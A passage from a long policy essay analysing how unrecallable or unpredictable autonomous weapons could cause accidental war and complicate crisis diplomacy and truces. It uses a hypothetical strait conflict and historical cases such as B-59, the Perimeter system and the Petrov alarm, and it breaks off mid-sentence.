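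Many mines have outlasted their wars by generations. Navies still clear mines from both world wars in the Baltic. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish divers disarmed contact mines that had drifted across the Black Sea, including one near the Bosphorus. Russia said that Ukrainian mines had broken loose in a storm, and Ukraine accused Russia of setting them adrift. If the mines had broken loose, they should have become harmless under the 1907 standard.

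Averna could apply the one-hour rule to its boats more easily than a navy in 1907 could apply it to mines, because a boat already carries a clock and a computer. The old objection to the rule would remain, because a minefield that has switched itself off no longer stops ships. Mines were easier to deal with in one respect, because they stay roughly where the navy put them and a captain with an accurate chart can sail around them.

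### Bombers that turned back and missiles that could not

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground. It wanted to get the bombers into the air on an uncertain warning without starting a war by mistake. The head of the Air Force explained the solution to the other service chiefs in 1958 (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). Crews would fly to a given point on their route and turn back unless they received a "go" word. In tests, 95 per cent of the aircraft had received the word. President Eisenhower approved the system that year under the name "Positive Control", according to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

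Positive control makes radio failures far less harmful. Suppose that 20 bombers take off and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving any message. Under positive control, one bomber on average would miss the order to attack and fly home, so the attack would lose a twentieth of its strength. If crews instead continued unless recalled, one bomber on average would miss the recall after a false alarm and drop a nuclear bomb, and the chance of at least one such attack would be 64 per cent.

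An enemy could exploit positive control by blocking the order to attack. The Air Force could tolerate some bombers missing the order because it had many of them, and they took hours to reach their targets. Averna's boats could follow a similar rule and attack only after a fresh order. But if the boats had to defend themselves within seconds, the order would often arrive too late.

The Air Force chief wrote that his bombers could take off on a false alarm without "the slightest risk". He was considering only the danger that American crews would attack by mistake. Soviet officers who detected the bombers could not have known that the crews were waiting for a code word. The chief had also instructed the Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency, which he could justify only because the bombers could be recalled. A reliable recall may therefore make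 a government more willing to send weapons out, and the other side will see them coming before it sees them turn back.

The same memorandum warned that ballistic missiles, by contrast, "could not be turned back" after a false alarm. Burr quotes a 1960 study for the National Security Council whose drafters doubted that the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. A new radar network would give at most fifteen minutes' notice, and the drafters wanted reports of actual explosions first. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961, telling a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it required 10,000 missiles. But by 1979 the American nuclear war plan included an option to launch on warning.

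The debate was about what leaders should know before firing, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. That approach suits a weapon like a missile, which does only what its owners decided before launch and cannot find a new target or start fighting another missile.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba. Unknown to the Americans, each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, American ships and aircraft hunted the submarines and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but it is unclear whether the crews received it. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, a critical review of the evidence, writes that the captain of B-59, one of the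 four submarines, had received it. However, the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, reports that the submarine commanders said in interviews that they never had.

The submarines could still hear from Moscow, but only by rising close to the surface at a fixed hour, which fell in daylight off Cuba. Drent recounts that one of the other submarines, B-36, needed 48 attempts to send one report. Moscow called back a fifth submarine, B-75, which carried two nuclear torpedoes, after Kennedy announced the blockade. A sixth, B-88, received an order to leave the waters off Pearl Harbor in November, but the order was cancelled the same day. These cases count against a strong reading of premise 5, because a recall can get through even poor communications if there are days to spare.

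Accounts differ on the rule for acting without contact. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk by the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, quotes written instructions that allowed conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. A Russian book that Drent reviews says the nuclear torpedo required a special order from the defence minister, but the National Security Archive reports oral instructions to use it if an American attack made a hole in the hull. A captain who had heard both rules would have had to decide which to follow.

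By 27 October, B-59's batteries were almost empty. The temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, described what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Captain Valentin Savitsky, who had failed to reach Moscow, became furious after an explosion louder than the earlier ones. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have started. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and surfaced.

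Historians disagree about how close B-59 came to firing. An essay from George Mason University takes the captain's order as fact and credits luck with preventing a world war. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) calls Orlov's description of the order controversial and reports that the other submarine commanders do not believe it. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing machinery.

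Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, later gave a different account, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. In his telling, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realized that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

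Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov was not on the tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in his 1997 talk he did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He said only that aircraft cannon fire and blinding lights shocked the captain, who could have dived by instinct and never learned whether the fire was aimed at him. Even the cannon fire is doubtful because, as Drent points out, the American carrier aircraft in question had no machine guns. The captain, Savitsky, died before researchers could interview him. The evidence supports the claim that he was frightened and thought he might be at war, but accounts of how far he went towards using the torpedo rely on what other men remembered decades later.

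In every version, the men aboard had to decide whether explosions or gunfire were an attack, and their first impression was wrong or incomplete. According to Arkhipov, once the captain could see again, it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine, and the later passes worried the crew less. A program with the rule "fire if attacked" would have received the same ambiguous signs. Unless its designers had foreseen signals that sounded like weapons, it could have fired after the first one, without the delay that the blocked stairway caused.

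But people also created much of the danger. Savitsky was hot, exhausted and angry, and a machine would not have been. B-59 is therefore weak evidence that one person out of contact will judge better than software, but better evidence for having a second person who can disagree. Sending a second boat with the same program would not give Averna the same protection, because both boats would probably make the same mistake.

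### Perimeter and the meaning of silence

Under positive control, a bomber crew that hears nothing goes home, but in Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system also known as Dead Hand, silence from the General Staff could bring a nuclear launch closer. According to *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' site HFUnderground, the system shut down if the links to the General Staff still worked and no more signs of an attack appeared for between 15 minutes and an hour, but if the links were dead, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

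Former insiders have confirmed parts of this. In the early 1980s, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), the Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich visited Perimeter's deep, spherical concrete bunkers, where a handful of duty officers might one day have to decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet Union tested the system in 1984. It is therefore reasonably well established that Perimeter existed and that its designers planned for people to make the final decision.

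Much else about the system is known only from the memories of a few people. It is not publicly known exactly what evidence of an attack the system required, who could activate it, whether it could ever have launched missiles without the duty officers, or what condition it is in today. The popular account of a computer that would have ended the world by itself is unproven, but the available evidence does not rule out that it could have.

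Perimeter may have been intended to make Soviet leaders more cautious. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, say it was meant to restrain them. A leader who was sure of retaliation later had less need to launch on a doubtful warning. This makes sense in the first-strike model, because assured retaliation makes waiting less dangerous. But Perimeter could restrain leaders only if they trusted it, and could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it. The columnist in West Hawaii Today recalls Yarynich calling the secrecy around Perimeter "utter stupidity".

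Officers in the bunker could not have told a cut cable from a destroyed government. In the common account, Perimeter therefore checked for signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost communications before acting. A boat programmed to fight more freely whenever it loses its link would have a weaker safeguard, since anything from jamming to a broken antenna could trigger the change. It would also have no duty officers to question the result.

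### Drones that lost their way

The closest precedents for a lost boat are uncrewed aircraft. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if this happened, but the Navy said a software fault prevented it from doing so. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. No one was hurt. The case shows that a sensible lost-contact rule can fail even without enemy interference.

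More recently, drones have crossed borders during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 a Soviet-built Tu-141 drone flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. Croatian investigators said it had carried a bomb, and both Russia and Ukraine denied sending it. The Tu-141 follows a route set before launch, so it may never have had a control link. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, while Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate.

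These drones were not known to be choosing their own targets, and neither incident led to a wider war. But the Polish case shows why a weapon that goes off course is a political problem as well as a technical one. If jamming was responsible, Russia may have been unable to call the drones back. Poland still had to decide what Russia had intended, and it could not have seen from the ground that the link had failed.

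### What is new about an autonomous weapon

States have therefore lived with weapons that cannot be recalled for more than a century, and no such weapon is known to have started a war by itself. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, also know of no accidental war. They write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation, and that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources to keep unintended escalation unlikely. This is a serious objection to premise 5 if the premise means that losing the ability to recall a weapon must lead to disaster.

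The older weapons, however, were limited in ways that an autonomous boat might not be:

| Weapon | Moves? | Chooses among targets? | Reacts to an opponent's moves? | Time active | Person aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored contact mine | No | No, it explodes on contact | No | Up to decades | No |
| Ballistic missile | Yes | No | No | About half an hour | No |
| Bomber under positive control | Yes | No, its target is set | Yes | Hours | Yes |
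| Submarine such as B-59 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Yes |
| Modern homing torpedo | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Minutes | No |
| Averna's boat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks | No |

Of these earlier weapons, the homing torpedo behaves most like the boat, and navies have accepted it because it soon runs out of power. The boat would have similar freedom for as long as a submarine patrol, but without a crew, which makes the historical record less reassuring than it first appears.

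Because the boat moves, Brell cannot mark it on a chart and avoid it. If the boat can also choose targets, Averna's president cannot decide beforehand exactly what it will attack, as she could with a missile. If it reacts to an opponent, that adds the uncertainty described in premise 2. A mine left behind after a truce is dangerous to a ship that touches it, but it will not classify the ship's turn as an attack and pursue the ship.

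These features can make up for one another. If Averna confined the boat to a small area and one type of target, and its permission to attack expired after ten minutes, it would be much like a torpedo, and experience with earlier weapons would be a good guide. A boat that roams the strait for a fortnight is more like B-59. Horowitz and colleagues similarly warn that uncrewed aircraft or vessels with nuclear weapons could slip out of their owners' control.

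People out of contact do not always show good judgement. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer in the Philippines, kept fighting the Second World War until 1974, 29 years after it ended. He dismissed genuine leaflets announcing Japan's surrender as enemy tricks. His rule for accepting orders was so strict that he gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him in person.

But a person who has lost contact can look for other evidence. The Soviet submarine crews had little news from Moscow, so they followed the crisis on American public radio. A captain in the strait might hear that Averna and Brell had agreed to a truce, and hold his fire until he could confirm it. An autonomous boat could receive the same broadcast and fail to act on it, because nobody had programmed it to stop in response to news.

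## What this does to diplomacy during a crisis

A government trying to settle a crisis makes promises about its own forces, for example that its ships will stop at a certain line or that nobody will fire while envoys talk. The argument is that autonomous weapons would deprive governments of the control they need to keep such promises and the time they need to make them. In *Presidential Control of Force* (1967), the political scientist Alexander George worked out what crisis diplomacy requires of armed forces. He compared the Korean War, in which President Truman lost control of a vital decision, with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy kept control.

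### A general and a blockade

In October 1950 Truman allowed General Douglas MacArthur to advance into North Korea. If Chinese troops appeared, MacArthur was to keep fighting as long as he judged he had a reasonable chance of success. By mid-November Truman's chief advisers thought MacArthur's forces were dangerously spread out, but each left it to someone else to tell the president. MacArthur advanced, and a Chinese offensive drove his troops into a long retreat. George stresses that MacArthur had not exceeded his instructions. Truman had let him decide how much risk to accept and did not take that decision back in time.

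A leader can lose control without any jamming, as Truman did with MacArthur, whose communications nobody had cut. Averna's president would delegate in a similar way if she let her boats fire whenever their software detected an attack. But Truman could have changed MacArthur's orders on any day before the advance, while the president may be unable to change her boats' orders.

George distinguishes a military capability from a "usable option", which a president is willing to use in a crisis because it achieves his aim in a way he thinks appropriate. In 1962 American aircraft could bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. But planners found they would also have to hit airfields and air defences, and they could not promise to destroy every missile. The bombs might also kill Russians, which would put the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure to retaliate. Many of Kennedy's advisers thought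 a naval blockade was weak, but he began with one because it could start without a shot and he could approve each step separately.

George drew seven requirements from these discussions. The table gives his verdicts on the two options, where he states them, and adds the likely effect of autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or recall.

| What a military move should do | Air strike on Cuba | Blockade of Cuba | Effect of unpredictable or unrecallable weapons |
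|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under the leader's control at each step | Not stated | Met | Damage |
| Clearly show resolve about a limited aim | Failed | Weak or uncertain | Damage |
| Work reliably and hit only the intended target | Failed | Not stated | Damage, although accurate weapons could help |
| Give the opponent no urgent need to escalate | Failed | Weak or uncertain | Help if only machines are lost, damage if people die |
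| Fit together with diplomacy | Failed | Met | Damage |
| Allow pauses | Not stated | Met | Damage |
| Not look like the start of a large war | Failed | Met | Damage from a swarm, little from a few boats |

Under later versions of George's list, a government should also show that it is willing to negotiate and should leave its opponent a way out. Kennedy did both in 1962. He offered a conditional pledge not to invade Cuba, and Khrushchev could avoid a clash at sea by keeping his ships away.

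### Control, pauses and a way out

A government gives up the most political control when it sends autonomous weapons on patrol before any shooting has started. Scharre observes that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the operator cannot get it back. A reusable drone can patrol an area and return, so launching one need not be a decision to use force. But if the drone is armed and fully autonomous, the government may have delegated to it both the choice of target and the decision to start hostilities. Scharre thinks a state might still prefer such patrols in a tense period, because the drones put no crew at risk, react quickly and can defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications.

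Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can handle ambiguous guidance, such as an instruction to a captain to defend his ship but not start a war. He was not sure AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way. He thought adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban missile crisis would make it more brittle and more likely to escalate.

Pauses are easily disrupted, and George wanted them to be long enough for the opponent to assess each move and to receive and consider proposals, without too much "noise" from other actions. Suppose each Avernan boat, independently of the others, has a 1 per cent chance per day of doing something that Brell interprets as a new threat. The chance of three days without such an incident is about 89 per cent with four boats on patrol and about 30 per cent with forty. The president can improve the odds by recalling most of the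 boats, but only if she can contact them.

Unreachable boats also make it harder to coordinate force with diplomacy. If Averna proposes talks and orders its boats back, 38 of them may turn round while two without a link keep advancing. Brell then receives an offer of talks while it sees boats advancing, and its officers will probably pay more attention to the advance.

Autonomous weapons could help a state avoid giving its opponent an urgent need to escalate. Leys's 2018 study describes five invented crises. In one, an American fighter and four autonomous escort aircraft fly through airspace over islands that China disputes with its neighbours. A Chinese drone comes so close that one of the escorts, unable to fire safely, rams it. Both sides respond by flying more uncrewed patrols. Like Lin-Greenberg, Leys expects such patrols to make crises of this kind less dangerous but more frequent.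 He compares the muted American reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone in December 2016 with the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January of that year.

Gunfire from a few boats need not look like the start of a large war, but gunfire from forty might. If forty crewed patrol craft opened fire in the same minute, Brell would have good reason to suspect an order. Forty autonomous boats might do the same because of one error in their shared software, but from Brell's coast it would look just like an ordered attack.

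The weapons may make it harder for an opponent to back down, though they hardly affect a government's ability to show that it wants to negotiate, since it can do that through envoys and offers. Khrushchev could turn his ships round because he could expect the US Navy to let them go. Brell's captains cannot be as sure that an autonomous boat would do the same. In the earlier accident, the software mistook a turn around a fishing net for an attack, and it might make the same mistake about a warship turning to leave.

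### What a swarm can signal

A military move works as a signal when the other side can trace it to a government's decision. Only a government can decide to send forty armed autonomous boats into a disputed strait, so their arrival shows some resolve. Their later movements are less informative because software chooses many of them.

Suppose Averna's president orders her forces five miles back to show that she wants to talk. Brell's analysts had put the chance of this happening today at 20 per cent, and they have a 90 per cent chance of seeing the withdrawal if she orders it. If Averna's forces are crewed ships that fall back without such an order on, say, 2 per cent of days, seeing the withdrawal raises the analysts' estimate to 92 per cent. But autonomous boats might fall back without such an order on 30 per cent of days, to save fuel or avoid bad weather. The same withdrawal then raises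 the estimate to only 43 per cent, and Brell will probably miss the gesture.

Brell could also mistake the boats' automatic movements for a deliberate signal. If the boats spread out because their software has found a better search pattern, Brell's officers might think they are preparing to attack. George warned that an unclear signal may lead an opponent to conclude that a government wants more than it has announced, or that it will settle for much less. Either conclusion makes an agreement harder to reach.

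Averna could avoid much of this by announcing movements beforehand. It could tell Brell at noon that all its boats will move two miles west at four o'clock. If they do, Brell learns both that the president wants to talk and that she controls the boats. But three boats staying put would show Brell that she does not control those three, so a government with any doubt about its links may prefer not to make the announcement.

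Machines are also a poor substitute for soldiers when a country signals its commitment by putting lives at risk. Leys draws on Schelling's observation that small American garrisons abroad could not stop an invasion, but the soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. He imagines Congress pressing the Pentagon to replace the American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. The sentries might fight as well as the soldiers, but nobody would mourn them, so South Korea might trust the American commitment less and build up its own forces, possibly with nuclear weapons.

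Robots that a president can call off would reassure South Korea less than soldiers do. The United States could restore the threat by programming the robots to strike North Korea if enough troops crossed the border, and to cut off contact with their commanders when they decided to strike. South Korea would then know that no president could call them off. But such robots would frighten everyone, including the United States, because, as Leys points out, a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set off a war that nobody wanted.

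### Disowning an attack

After an Avernan boat sinks a Brellian patrol craft by mistake, Averna's president can say that she ordered no attack, but Brellia can't rely on her denial because she would say the same if she had ordered one.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows that a denial is worth little by itself. Scharre's book *Army of None* dates it to the night of 26 September. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and the Soviet Union was on high alert for retaliation, according to AI and Faith's review of the book. The new satellite warning system then reported five American missiles. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov, the officer on watch, did not trust the new system. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although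 he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

Suppose Petrov had passed the alarm on, and Soviet leaders had asked Washington about it over the hotline. The Americans would truthfully have denied any attack, but Moscow might have had little reason to believe them. If an innocent government always denies an attack and a guilty one does so 95 per cent of the time, a denial should lower the estimated probability of an attack only from 50 per cent to about 49. Petrov's own reasons for doubt were stronger evidence because they didn't depend on what Americans said.

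The 1983 alarm would also have been proved false within about half an hour, when no missiles arrived. After the sinking of a patrol craft, Brell knows that the attack happened but needs to know whether anyone ordered it, and it cannot find that out by waiting.

A government that wants to avoid a conflict may accept an unconvincing denial. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologized and called the attack a mistake, and the United States accepted this, although Iraq did not let American investigators question the pilot. Washington saw Iran as the greater danger in the Gulf at the time and had little wish to fight Iraq.

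Leys thinks autonomous weapons could make such an explanation easier for governments to accept. In another of his scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several politicians, and Russia says the targeting system may have malfunctioned. Turkey demands American military action. Nobody can check the Russian claim, but the United States, which wants to avoid a war, can treat the attack as a possible accident and ask for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. He admits that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility. The experiments on machine error suggest that people do not readily excuse a machine that breaks a rule.

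If Brell forgives every attack that Averna blames on a malfunction, Averna can also order a small attack, falsely call it a malfunction and keep whatever it gained. Brell therefore has a reason to forgive less readily each time, even if every incident is a real accident.

### Making a denial credible

Averna can support its denial with actions that an attacker would be reluctant to take. Suppose the sinking has left Brell's ministers 83 per cent sure that Averna ordered it, as in the earlier example of boats that seldom have accidents. Averna then brings all its boats back to port in daylight. If an innocent government would do this 90 per cent of the time and an attacker only 20 per cent, the ministers' estimate should fall to about 53 per cent. Averna also hands over the boat's records. If 70 per cent of innocent governments but only 30 per cent of attackers could do so convincingly, the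 estimate falls to about 32 per cent. The withdrawal alone would keep Brell from attacking if its threshold for war were 60 per cent, but both steps together would not quite be enough if the threshold were 30 per cent.

A visible stand-down is persuasive mainly because an attacker would be giving up the position it had just fought for. But the withdrawal also shows Brell how many boats Averna has, how quickly they respond to an order and whether any fail to return. Brell could also take the strait while it is empty. An admiral might therefore offer to withdraw only half the boats, which would give up less but also be less persuasive to Brell.

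**Shared records** could show what the boat detected, how it classified the patrol craft and when it last had contact with headquarters. They would also reveal the range of its sensors and what makes it fire, which could help Brell evade or provoke it. Brell may suspect a forgery, and checking the files could take weeks. The records may also be lost if the boat sinks, or be withheld, as when the Soviet Union secretly recovered the South Korean airliner's flight recorders and kept them until the 1990s. Leys discusses a Defense Science Board proposal for a "black box" that would record why an autonomous weapon acted as it did, but he doubts that a report after the event would help much if the malfunction had already led to a conflict.

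**Compensation** is the easiest of the three to offer because it reveals almost nothing about the weapons, but that also makes it the weakest evidence that the attack was an accident. A government that wanted the strait would willingly pay for one patrol craft, so only a very large payment would distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. Compensation is also slow. Iraq paid the families of those killed on the *Stark* two years after the attack. A prompt promise to pay could still help Brell's ministers explain to their public why they were not retaliating.

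All of this assumes that Averna knows what happened. If the boat has no communications link, the president may first hear of the sinking from Brell. If she denies responsibility at once, as her officials may urge, and wreckage later proves that the boat was hers, Brell will have less reason to believe anything else she says. She would be safer saying that she ordered no attack and is trying to find out whether one of her boats made one, although this sounds weaker than a denial.

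### A truce at noon

The same difficulty is worse during a truce. Suppose Averna and Brell are already fighting. At ten in the morning Averna sends a boat into the northern half of the strait with no communications link and permission to attack Brellian warships for twelve hours. The two governments then agree on a truce that begins at noon. At six in the evening the boat sinks a Brellian frigate, killing thirty sailors.

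At noon Averna's navy knows that the boat is out there and that nobody can stop it before ten at night, though the navy may not have told the negotiators. Brell does not know that the boat exists. Averna could warn Brell, but Brell would then know where to hunt for the boat and that Averna cannot control it. Averna's officers might also stay silent because they think the boat will probably not meet anything.

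At six, Brell knows that it has lost a frigate six hours into a truce. Averna may know less, because the boat cannot report. Averna can probably show that a boat left port at ten, especially if Brell's own radar detected it leaving. It will find it much harder to show that the boat had no link, because there are no messages to produce as evidence. Even if Brell accepts that Averna could not reach the boat, it may suspect that Averna chose such a boat in order to strike after noon and blame the earlier launch.

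Averna can offer Brell the boat's speed, its description, its remaining ammunition and permission to sink it. At 20 knots the boat could be anywhere within 80 nautical miles of the wreck by ten o'clock, so Brell can protect its ships by moving them farther away or into port. Averna can also keep the rest of its forces at home and promise compensation. But it cannot promise that there will be no second attack in the next four hours, although it expects none after ten. If Brell waits and that prediction comes true, Brell will have more reason to believe Averna, but its ministers would have to go those four hours without responding to thirty deaths.

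A warning at noon would have been much better evidence, because an attacker would be unlikely to give Brell a chance to move its frigates out of the boat's reach. Brell would probably have cleared the area, and if the boat had found a ship anyway, Averna could have pointed to its warning from six hours before the attack. Averna would have given up some military secrets to protect the truce. The warning would have been more useful if the boat could not leave a small area, because Brell could not reasonably clear the whole strait.

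Sent out without a link, the boat had no contact to lose. Suppose instead that it leaves port with a link that fails at eleven. What happens next then depends on its lost-contact rule:

| Lost-contact rule | What the boat does in the afternoon | What Averna can tell Brell at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Heads home without attacking | One boat is coming back, and Brell should let it pass |
| Wait | Holds its position and its fire | One boat is near a stated position and will not attack |
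| Disarm | Drifts or sinks itself | The boat is harmless, though Brell cannot see this from a distance |
| Finish the assigned task | May still attack the ships it was sent to attack | Those ships are in danger until ten |
| Continue freely | May attack any warship it finds | Every warship in reach is in danger until ten |

Under the first three rules, Averna can make a promise about the boat even though it cannot reach it. The promise is weaker if the boat may still shoot in self-defence, because a Brellian crew that comes close to check on it could look like an attacker. Under the last two rules, the president can offer only a warning. A simpler solution would be to limit permission to attack to two hours. It would then have expired at noon, just as the truce began, but the navy would have had to send out six boats in turn to cover the same twelve hours.

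### Wars that outlast the peace

When communications were slow, fighting often continued after a peace treaty was signed. The British suffered about 2,000 casualties at the Battle of New Orleans, two weeks after the signing of the Treaty of Ghent. The battle did not violate the treaty, which required fighting to stop only after both Britain and the United States had ratified it, in February 1815.

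The negotiators had also allowed for slow news at sea. Each side had to return any ship it captured after a grace period, which ranged from 12 days after ratification off much of the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters. In June 1815 the American warship *Peacock* still fired on a British East India Company brig near Java, even though the brig's officers had told the Americans that the war was over. The peace survived both incidents.

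Averna and Brell could copy the idea with a truce that begins at ten at night in the northern half of the strait and at noon elsewhere. They would have to admit to each other where their unreachable weapons were, which the negotiators at Ghent did not have to do. Attacks after the truce would also be harder to remedy than in 1815, because a government can return a captured ship but not one that a boat has sunk. Everyone in 1815 knew that news took weeks to cross an ocean, whereas a minister today expects an order to arrive in seconds and may assume that any attack after a truce was deliberate.

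The last of Leys's five scenarios shows how such an attack could wreck a negotiation. A war in the South China Sea begins when an autonomous American aircraft fires on a Chinese air-defence system, and both machines are destroyed along with the records that might have explained why the aircraft fired. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Before losing its own, the United States sends out a handful of autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit they cannot call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

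Leys presents his scenarios as illustrations, and he chose to have China break off the talks in this one. A real Chinese government might have had unreachable weapons of its own and a strong interest in keeping the ceasefire. The scenario also leaves out what would have happened if the Americans had declared the submersibles before the ceasefire began. But it does show why the damage is hard to repair. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a coercive threat needs a matching assurance, because an opponent has no reason to give in unless giving in makes it safe. Japan could offer that assurance in 1945 because holdouts such as Onoda could do little harm, but a submersible that can sink a cruiser is a much larger exception to a promise of peace.

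Political scientists who study how wars end often stress two obstacles: disagreement about who would win if the fighting continued, and doubt that the other side will keep a bargain, which is called the commitment problem. Unrecallable weapons make the commitment problem worse in an unusual way, because Brell may believe that Averna's president sincerely wants peace but doubt that she can stop weapons already launched.

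Unpredictable weapons could also make it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win. Both sides normally learn something about their relative strength from battle. But according to Leys, uncertainty about how rival autonomous weapons interact will not decline with time, because armed forces will keep replacing the weapons and lessons from old models may not apply to new ones. If Averna loses twenty boats, its admirals can tell the president that new software will do better the next day, and Brell cannot easily prove them wrong.

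In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre says he suspects that, politically, people will have to suffer and die before wars end. If so, a battle between machines might settle nothing, and governments would keep building replacements until the fighting reached people. This is conjecture, and it does not fit every war, since a state can also run out of money or factories. But it counts against the hope that two swarms could fight out a dispute and their governments would then accept the result.

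### Could weapons beyond recall hasten a settlement?

An opponent who knows that nobody can recall a weapon might settle sooner to avoid facing it. Leys cites Jeremy Straub, who has compared autonomous weapons designed to have no contact with their commanders to nuclear deterrents. No government could lose its nerve and call such weapons off, so the threat to use them would be easier to believe.

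Whether this hastens a settlement depends mainly on whether the weapons have already left. Suppose Averna has boats at sea that will do 30 units of damage to Brell over the next day, in the same units as the first-strike model, and plans to send a second group tomorrow that would do another 30. Brell thinks it could win better terms, worth 20, by holding out for one more day. Settling today wouldn't reduce the damage from the first group, but it would prevent the 30 from the second, which is more than the 20 Brell would give up. If Averna sent both groups at once, Brell would suffer 60 units of damage whatever it did and might as well hold out for the better terms.

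Only the weapons still in port therefore help diplomacy here, because the president can hold them back if Brell agrees. She also has a reason to settle before they leave, since she will have to answer for anything they do after a truce. But both governments would be negotiating against a deadline, which cuts into the time that George wanted them to have.

Weapons already at sea could still help diplomacy if a settlement made them less dangerous. Averna might tell Brell where its boats are likely to be, or help to hunt them down. In Leys's scenario, China could make its ships safer by letting the United States restore its satellite links and recall its submersibles. Both sides would gain, but the United States could also use the satellites to direct a new attack, and China would have to trust it not to do so just after an American submersible had sunk a Chinese cruiser.

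## Measures to limit the danger

An accidental war can happen only if all five premises hold, so governments can prevent it by making any one of them false. Making a premise less likely to hold also helps. If two measures each halve the chance of a different premise holding, and the premises are independent, together they cut the chance that all five hold to a quarter of what it was.

| Premise | Measures against it | Main objection |
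|---|---|---|
| 1. The weapons meet | Zones closed to autonomous weapons | The side that stays out may lose the area |
| 2. Nobody can predict them | Limits on targets, area, time and ammunition, or a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Governments disagree about what counts as predictable |
| 3. A clash grows before people stop it | Human approval for the first shot, automatic halts | The slower side may lose the fight |
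| 4. Governments misread the clash, or strike first | Rules for encounters, hotlines, shared records | A government that planned an attack can use them too |
| 5. Nobody can recall the weapons | Off switches, expiry times, cautious lost-contact rules | An enemy can exploit them by jamming |

### Keeping the weapons apart

Keeping autonomous patrols apart gives people time to recall them. Two boats heading towards each other, both at 20 knots, close the gap at 40 knots. If an operator needs three minutes to notice a problem and her superiors need five to decide on a recall, the boats cover about 5.3 nautical miles between them in those eight minutes. A gap of ten miles between the patrols would therefore give both navies time to turn their boats round. It would give them much less time against missiles, since one flying at 600 knots crosses ten miles in a minute.

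North and South Korea agreed to a similar exclusion zone in 2018. As part of a wider agreement, they banned drones within 10 kilometres of their land border in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended part of the agreement. North Korea abandoned it the next day, and South Korea suspended the rest in 2024. Governments are most tempted to abandon exclusion zones when relations are bad, which is also when the zones are most useful.

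Another problem with a zone in the strait is that both governments want the water it would cover. If Averna withdraws its boats and Brell does not, Brell gains the strait. A narrower rule would exclude only weapons in autonomous mode, so both navies could keep crewed ships in the strait and maintain their claims. However, Brell cannot see which mode an Avernan boat is in. A rule against all armed, uncrewed boats would require both navies to give up more, but the governments could check most of it with a coastal radar and a few patrol aircraft.

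### Slowing the first exchange

Navies could require a person to approve the first shot in any encounter. This would cause delay, which can make a first strike more tempting. In the most dangerous version of the first-strike model, Averna would lose 30 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so its threshold for attacking was *p* = 0.3, where *p* is the believed chance of a Brellian attack. It attacked because the boats had raised *p* from about 0.24 to 0.31.

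Suppose both navies now require approval and that this prevents all accidental battles. Then *p* falls back to about 0.24. But Averna's boats are now slower to defend themselves, so its loss from being struck first rises:

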